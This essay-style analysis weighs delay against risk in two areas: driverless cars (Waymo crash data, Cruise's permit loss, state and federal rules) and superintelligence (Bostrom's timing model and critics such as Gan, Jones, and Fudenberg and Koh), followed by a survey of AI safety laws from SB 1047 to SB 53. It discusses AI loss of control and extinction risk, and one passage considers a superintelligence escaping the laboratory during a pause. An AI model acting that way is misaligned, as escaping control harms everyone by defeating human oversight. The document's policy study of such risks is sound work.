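Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about three instead of 58.

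| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

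Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The results have been fairly stable. In the 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo also reported 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The human figures come from police records of passenger-car crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. They also raise the human injury figures to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

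Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and lets anyone download the data. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury liability claims than vehicles in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company that reports driverless crashes, compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large drop in crashes at intersections.

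The average human driver is not a very demanding standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. The cities where it operates get little snow, and its cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer where they drive now, but it provides little evidence about other companies' cars or about country roads in winter.

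It also weakens RAND's assumption about learning. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. After nearly forty times as much driving, the figure is 82 per cent. Waymo entered new cities and refined its methods in the meantime, so the software may have improved more than this suggests. Still, its cars had passed RAND's 75 per cent mark for injuries with a small fleet. A regulator who demanded that level of safety and accepted 7 million miles as proof would hardly have delayed Waymo.

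Deaths are still too rare to show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US road death rate as about 1.34 per 100 million miles, which would mean 3.6 deaths over Waymo's total distance. If Waymo's true rate were half that, there would be a 16 per cent chance of no deaths and an 11 per cent chance of four or more. A record with no deaths, or one worse than the human average, could therefore be luck. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the size of that fall is still unknown.

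### What a year's delay would cost

A simple estimate multiplies annual road deaths by the share of driving that driverless cars do and by the reduction in deaths per mile. Suppose that 40,000 Americans would otherwise die each year, that driverless cars prevent 80 per cent of deaths per mile, and that their share of driving rises steadily from zero to 80 per cent over 40 years. The share then grows by two percentage points a year. Starting a year late leaves it two points lower in each of those 40 years, so the annual cost is

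40,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 640 deaths

and the total is 25,600. Most of those deaths would be decades away, when ordinary cars may also be safer. If driverless cars never did more than a quarter of all driving, the total would be 8,000.

The 80 per cent reduction is the weakest assumption, because it is based on Waymo's result for injuries on city streets, while many fatal crashes happen on freeways and rural roads. The estimate also assumes that people don't drive more when they no longer have to steer, but this matters less, because they would have to drive five times as much to cancel the reduction.

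Such estimates go wrong when they assume that driverless cars were ready and only the law kept them off the road. Goldin (2024), in *New Studies*, reports a claim by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that full deployment could have saved 1,300 lives in California between 2020 and 2022. Roughly 13,000 people died on the state's roads in those years, so driverless cars would have needed to do at least a tenth of the state's driving, even if they never had a fatal crash. Waymo's early study covered 7.1 million miles, which is less than Californians drive in an hour.

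### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, which General Motors owned, was Waymo's main rival. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. Cruise had hundreds of cars and planned to enter many more cities.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her too. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver might also have failed to stop in time, but few would have driven on with someone under the car.

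Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise showed ended before the dragging, while Cruise insisted it had shown all of it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to show the full video but internet problems interfered in some meetings, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

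The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors, which had spent about $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the collision was probably not the only reason.

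### Whether haste or rules cost more time

Kalra warned in RAND's 2017 article that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The 2023 backlash stopped Cruise, while Waymo kept its permit and expanded. As with drug approval, officials could identify a victim but not anyone whom driverless cars had saved. But the department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting its cars' safety. If Cruise had given a full account on the first day, it might have been able to correct the software and return, so its conduct after the crash may have done as much damage as the crash itself.

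Arizona's experience suggests that rules were not the main obstacle in the early years. The state required very little of driverless cars, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. If permits had been holding the technology back, driverless taxis should have spread quickly through Arizona and other permissive states, but for several years they barely spread. The cars could not yet handle enough places at a reasonable cost, and no company had a consumer car to sell like the one in RAND's 2020 example.

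From late 2023 to 2025, haste probably delayed driverless cars more than rules did, since no new restriction took as many of them off American roads as Cruise's collapse. Rules matter more in 2026, because Waymo has cars that work and some large cities don't allow them.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law on driverless cars. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017, but it never became law. The latest attempt, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to document why their cars are safe and create a national database of crash and mileage data (PolicySoup, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). It would also override state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie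 Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to reach an agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

Congress has made more progress on driverless trucks than on driverless cars. In May, a House committee advanced a transport bill with the first federal framework for driverless commercial trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The firm was unsure whether Congress would agree on cars.

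Some of the newest proposals address failures that crash statistics can miss. Waymo's cars have delayed emergency crews, worsened traffic jams and driven through construction zones, according to Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance could cause a death without hitting anyone. In July Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, proposed national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency crews. The Trump administration, which generally wants fewer rules for these cars, is also drafting safety requirements for how they behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. Texas also has a new law on driverless cars. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026)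 mentions a Waymo that tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way and another that drove into flood water.

### Jobs and other reasons to say no

Much of New York's resistance to robotaxis is about jobs, though safety is also a concern. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it lacked support, including in the legislature (*New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026). Streetsblog Empire State attributes the reversal to lawmakers and organised labour (*Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs*, 2026). Street safety groups and cab drivers' unions both objected, according to 6sqft (*Hochul nixes robotaxis outside NYC*, 2026). In New York City, Waymo's trial of eight cars, each with a person at the wheel, expired in March, and Zipper writes in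 *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026) that the mayor does not seem eager to revive it.

In Washington, D.C., the two kinds of restriction appeared in one bill. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes two safety measures, a requirement to report crashes within 12 hours and a power to stop dangerous operators immediately. The bill would also have given ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively, paid to retrain those who lost their work, and required a fifth of each fleet to be wheelchair-accessible by 2034. It would have limited each company to 200 cars and the whole city to 800, which could serve either purpose.

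Companies would have needed to drive 75,000 driverless miles in the city before applying to run a commercial service, a weaker test than it looked. At the human crash rate Waymo uses, a car no safer than the average driver would have about a 75 per cent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The test can reveal whether a car gets confused at local junctions, but it can't establish that the car is safer than a human driver. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra said nobody yet knew how to demonstrate that before release. Waymo's record elsewhere would have been much better evidence.

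A council committee killed the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). A month earlier Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, had called rushing the change "irresponsible" because AI was expected to displace workers (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). More crash data would not resolve that objection, because safer and cheaper cars are likely to replace more drivers.

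Protecting drivers' incomes is a legitimate aim, but doing so by keeping out self-driving cars leads to more injuries. A fleet of 800 cars would prevent about nine serious-injury crashes a year if each car drove about 1,100 miles a week, which seems to be roughly Waymo's average, and the fleet matched Waymo's safety record elsewhere. Rogers estimated that paid rides would probably not have begun before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill, so the vote has not yet deprived the city of any of that benefit.

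## Calculating what a delay to superintelligence would cost

Andreessen is wrong to call deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Murder means killing someone on purpose, while a lawmaker who delays an AI system fails to prevent deaths from cancer or heart disease, usually in the hope of preventing other deaths. If failing to save a life were murder, anyone who could afford to buy mosquito nets for strangers and didn't would be guilty too. But his accusation raises the serious question of whether people alive today would live longer on average if powerful AI came sooner, even though it might kill them.

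The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people afraid of AI. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work could end humanity. He has also made the most careful attempt to work out what delaying such AI would mean. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when to launch it if only the interests of existing people count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, because it gives no weight to people who will exist only if we make certain choices.

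### Russian roulette or heart surgery

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a dangerous heart operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day.

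He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that worked as intended might develop medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

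If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

Life expectancy is an average, so it can hold up even when a person would very probably die on the first day. At the 97 per cent limit, it does so only because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. Bostrom adds in a footnote that x could also stand for the share of people who die. The formula therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of extinction the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch. When a critic raised this online, Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model only to show where life expectancy stops rising, not to show that such a risk is acceptable, although his paper lists the limit under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". He built his later models to include some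 of what the first one leaves out.

### How long to wait

A launch can also be postponed while researchers make the system safer. Let m be the share of people who die each year, p the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and k the rate at which research reduces p. If the few years before the launch count for nothing, the aim is to maximise each person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Waiting slightly longer lowers that chance at the rate m and raises it at the rate kp/(1 − p). The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

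p/(1 − p) = m/k

With 40 years of remaining life, m is 1/40, or 0.025. Suppose k is 0.25, so research removes about 22 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Then m/k is 0.1, and the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to about 9 per cent. The risk takes just over three years to fall to that level from 20 per cent.

Bostrom's appendix also counts the years people live before the launch. His formula for the best wait is

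t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m + k)/(m − m₁)]

where p₀ is the starting risk and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. For the same example it gives 3.3 years. The answer barely changes because three years are trivial beside 1,400.

The table shows some of Bostrom's results. The first figure in each cell is the result if all future years count equally, and the second is the result if each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before.

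| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once / at once | at once / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

(One cell of his full table seems to be a mistake. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year he gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

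Launching early can be the best choice even when it is dangerous. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and research removes only 1 per cent of that risk a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. Another year of work would lower the risk by half a percentage point, and 2.5 per cent of people would die in that time.

The 2.5 per cent death rate is too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first few years, when most people now alive are still young or middle-aged. With m at 0.0076, the best moment in the example comes when the risk has fallen to 3 per cent, after about seven and a half years, which is more than double the wait at the higher rate.

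Bostrom acknowledges that the best date also differs from person to person. In the same example, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait about 17 years, or slightly less because the risk of death rises with age. Bostrom argues that governments that give extra weight to the worst-off should lean towards the old, the sick and the poor, and therefore an earlier date.

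### What a very long life is worth

Discounting future years usually favours a longer wait, because it reduces the value of the extra years of life that superintelligence could bring. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking, if the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, therefore falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

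The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, since impatient people want the better life soon. Bostrom also accounts for most people valuing their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Few would toss a coin for double their remaining life if tails meant immediate death. He combines a moderate version of this caution with a 3 per cent discount rate and a life that is twice as good after the launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, after which the launch would still have a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

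### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his advice on timing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for the next year, and then more slowly. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and the system is ready today, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system is five years away but developers could speed up, they should finish it immediately and then pause for the same length of time.

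The most common pauses in his results are 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, which are the points where he assumed research would slow down. His guesses about the length of each stage therefore largely determine the answer. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

Setting a fixed launch date is also worse than letting test results decide when to launch. Bostrom models tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In one scenario, when the system is five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. The benefit disappears if developers launch despite a failed test.

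A badly run pause could do more harm than no pause at all. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company pausing to use its lead for safety work, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that such leads last only a few months, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

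### Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He had already noticed that speed matters more if only existing people count, so the two papers differ mainly in whose lives they include.

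Even someone who counts future generations shouldn't delay superintelligence for ever, because a war or an engineered disease might destroy civilisation first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that risk against the risk from AI. The timing formula still works if m stands for the yearly chance of such a disaster. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the best moment in the earlier example comes after about 16 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.4 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people should be willing to accept a higher risk.

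Most people probably hold a view somewhere between the two, and even a modest concern for future people lengthens the best wait in the example. With Bostrom's death rate, the best wait rises from about three years to six if the survival of humanity matters as much as the long lives of everyone now alive, and to about 14 if it matters ten times as much.

The argument from future generations also has a gap, because machines that replaced humanity might build a civilisation themselves. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts AI with a giant asteroid, which would leave nobody to build one. Anyone who cares only about total wellbeing has to explain why the machines' civilisation would be worth less, perhaps because the machines would feel nothing. People who care about humanity in particular don't face this problem.

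Bostrom told his online critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a sound ethics. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than everyone who might ever live. That is fair, but governments also build flood defences and store nuclear waste safely to protect people not yet born. In the worked example, even a little concern for future people lengthens the wait by years.

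### Growth against extinction

Andreessen's main argument for AI is that it will make people rich. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in 2024 how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of ending humanity, and society chooses when to stop developing it. The growth is worth the risk as long as

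(value of a year of life) / (a year's consumption) < 10%/1% = 10

Jones puts this ratio at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because another year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to another purchase. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the ratio takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people would consume 55 times as much, and the chance that humanity had died out would be one in three.

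Jones also tries a steeper fall in the value of extra money, in which doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them instead of half as much. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4 per cent. Even unlimited wealth would raise people's wellbeing by only a sixth, so wealth is a weak reason to risk extinction unless people keep gaining much from extra consumption. Longer life is a stronger reason, because, as Bostrom notes, far more risk is worth taking in Jones's model if AI also lowers death rates.

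### Consent and what people want

Bostrom's patient can refuse the operation, but a person who opposes superintelligence can't opt out if someone else launches it. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent and calls the omission elitist.

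Bostrom replies that analysing an operation doesn't take the decision away from the patient. That is true, and anyone asked to consent would need this kind of analysis. But the analysis doesn't settle who should decide, and a company that launched early could use his figures to justify ignoring everyone else. Requiring a majority has a drawback too, because a cautious majority would decide for dying people who wanted to take the risk. Still, most of those people would lose a chance of rescue, whereas a launch could take decades of life from people who had refused.

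Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He thinks an ordinary person would probably find it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for accepting a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Bostrom considers people's love for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents might wait for the sake of the young while the young might hurry for the sake of the old. Häggström objects that this covers only relatives who already exist.

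Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to counter the view that life beyond about seventy adds little. More than two thirds of the patients said that if they had a year left, they would give up at most a month of it for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even when they are ill, but it also suggests that many of them would refuse a gamble that might kill them tomorrow.

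### Living longer without superintelligence

Much of the case for hurrying depends on there being no other way to stop people dying of old age. LessWrong contributor DaystarEld points out that Bostrom never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by weaker AI, will greatly extend life in the next few decades. Bostrom does calculate that if medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, waiting fifty years would expose people to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

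DaystarEld's criticism is sound, because a possibility that could add decades to the optimal wait should be assigned a probability. Bostrom answers that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. Until treatments for ageing exist, the prospect of them should lengthen the wait only in proportion to their likelihood. That prospect is also a strong reason to develop medical AI quickly while holding back more general systems.

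### When a month of delay is worth most

Bostrom wants the pause to come late, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, usually finds that earlier is better. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger AI. His example covers the 18 months between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. He uses a forecasting group's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI for good during that time if nobody slows down.

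A month's pause lets researchers learn things that make all later systems safer, but it also means another month of running the current one. Its value is

(share of later danger removed by a month's research) × (danger still ahead) − (danger of running the current system for a month)

Gan adds up danger over time to get a total, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start, stopping for a month lowers H by about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which reduces the probability from 75 to about 72 per cent. Stopping helps less later, because less danger is left to remove and the current system is more dangerous. After nearly 16 of the 18 months, stopping does more harm than good.

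On these numbers, waiting easily passes even Bostrom's test. If losing control killed everyone, lowering the risk of it by three percentage points would save, in expectation, about 240 million of the eight billion people alive, while about five million would die during the month of waiting.

In Gan's example, pausing for a full year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Starting the pause later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings lose much of their value as AI advances. If research becomes three times as productive and half the knowledge loses its value, the best time to start is around month nine. The risk then falls to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

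Gan and Bostrom disagree less than it seems. Gan's first month comes when AI can already automate software engineering, which may be late in Bostrom's first stage. The main difference is that the danger in Bostrom's model comes from the launch, while in Gan's it also comes from operating a powerful system during the pause. If a finished superintelligence could escape from the laboratory, pausing before launch would be much less safe than Bostrom's harbour metaphor suggests.

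In his figures, Gan also assumes that safety research works. If it were less than about 57 per cent as productive as in his example, no rule could keep the monthly risk under his limit without delaying development by more than a year. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only increase the danger.

### Why companies might race anyway

Bostrom's late pause requires a company to stop when it is closest to the prize. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study why such a joint pause is hard to arrange. In their model, two companies advance a technology that might destroy both of them. While the risk is low, each wants to continue regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too.

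If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, they always stop at or before a definite point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and do the same. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or thinks that its rival is probably reckless enough never to stop, both may race until there is a disaster. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because it gives each company a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

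This gives some support to Verdon's claim that nobody can stop progress, but only when companies can't observe or trust each other. Inspections that quickly reveal whether a rival's data centres are idle could change the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger ends when development stops, so the companies in their model face none of the risk that Gan attributes to systems already running.

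### The assumptions that decide the answer

If nobody discounts the future, it hardly matters whether success brings 1,400 years of life or 5,000, since both are far longer than 40 years. The starting risk and the speed of safety research matter much more. With today's actual death rate and a starting risk of 20 per cent, waiting is worthwhile if research removes more than about 3 per cent of that risk a year. If the starting risk is 1 per cent, research would have to remove more than half of it a year. Verdon, who thinks the risk is close to zero, and Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is almost certain, could therefore use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

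Moral assumptions can matter just as much. Suppose again that the risk is 1 per cent, but that the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of another disaster ending civilisation. Research then has to remove only about 9 per cent of the risk a year to justify a delay. All these formulas treat extinction as the worst outcome, but a permanent tyranny might be worse. That is a reason to wait if a hasty launch would lead to tyranny, but a reason not to wait if enforcing a ban would. A superintelligence with the wrong goals also might not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction could be lower than the chance of losing control.

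Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and estimates of the risk itself range from almost nothing to near certainty. People alive today would lose many years of life to a delay if the risk were tiny or research could barely reduce it. If the risk is near 20 per cent and research makes even modest progress, they would lose more by launching superintelligence now than by waiting.

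## AI safety laws from 2023 to 2026 and whether they slowed AI

Lawmakers have to act before researchers agree on how dangerous AI is, but so far they have required little of the companies that build it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature went much further in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required safety work on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

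### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to include tests for "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

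From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report serious incidents. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

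### What investors and start-ups said it would do

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the opposition to California's SB 1047. Its *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* predicted that most start-ups would have to relocate and that open-source AI research in America would be "completely crushed". More than 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

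The firm was more specific in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 2 August, writing that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training (a16z, 2024). Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but start-ups don't necessarily spend all the money they raise on computing power for one model.

The letter also warned about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a16z pointed out that three existing models already exceeded that number. But those models were among the largest in the world, and they had exceeded it in their original training. To reach the threshold, a start-up would have needed almost as much computing power for fine-tuning as Meta had used to train its biggest model from scratch.

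Some of the firm's complaints were fair when it made them. The version of the bill it read set no minimum cost for fine-tuning and required executives to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows two more rounds of amendments, on 19 and 22 August. The final bill covered fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million, and it no longer included the perjury clause.

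Opponents continued to claim that the shutdown rule would kill open models, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Lovely's *Lies and deception* calls this false, and the final text supports him, since it required developers to shut down only models they controlled. It also required them to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm. This was a problem for open models, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. A cautious company might therefore have stopped publishing its best models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worried this would hurt universities and small companies. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, keeping its weights private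 would be the right decision.

Perhaps the best objection came from House Science Committee Democrats, who wrote that the standards and tests the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". A developer can't easily show that it took reasonable care when experts disagree about what a good safety test is. The bill partly dealt with this by letting courts compare a developer's safety plan with its competitors' plans, but a developer could still have learned only in court that its tests were inadequate.

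### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes the firm's campaign against the bill as a "winning crusade". The investors' main complaint was that the bill would catch small companies. Newsom (2024) worried about curtailing innovation, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a catastrophe before acting.

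Newsom's argument gained some support in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Its final training run cost about $5.6 million in computing power, so SB 1047 would not have applied to it. But a bill covering every model with that training cost would have applied to many more start-ups.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that Newsom recruited experts to advise on a replacement when he vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. The law sets no particular standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They don't have to hire an auditor or be able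 to shut a model down.

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
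| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul had it rewritten to resemble SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, wrote that she "guts the RAISE Act". Illinois has since revived one of SB 1047's stronger ideas, the independent audit.

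### The attempt to block state laws

The accelerationists' main political aim has been pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. They argue that a company can't follow fifty different rulebooks. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, though most did not become law. Their argument is reasonable in general but weaker for frontier safety laws, because California, New York and Illinois require much the same documents.

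In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, so the group Leicht calls an "accelerationist coalition" in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* still needed Congress to override them.

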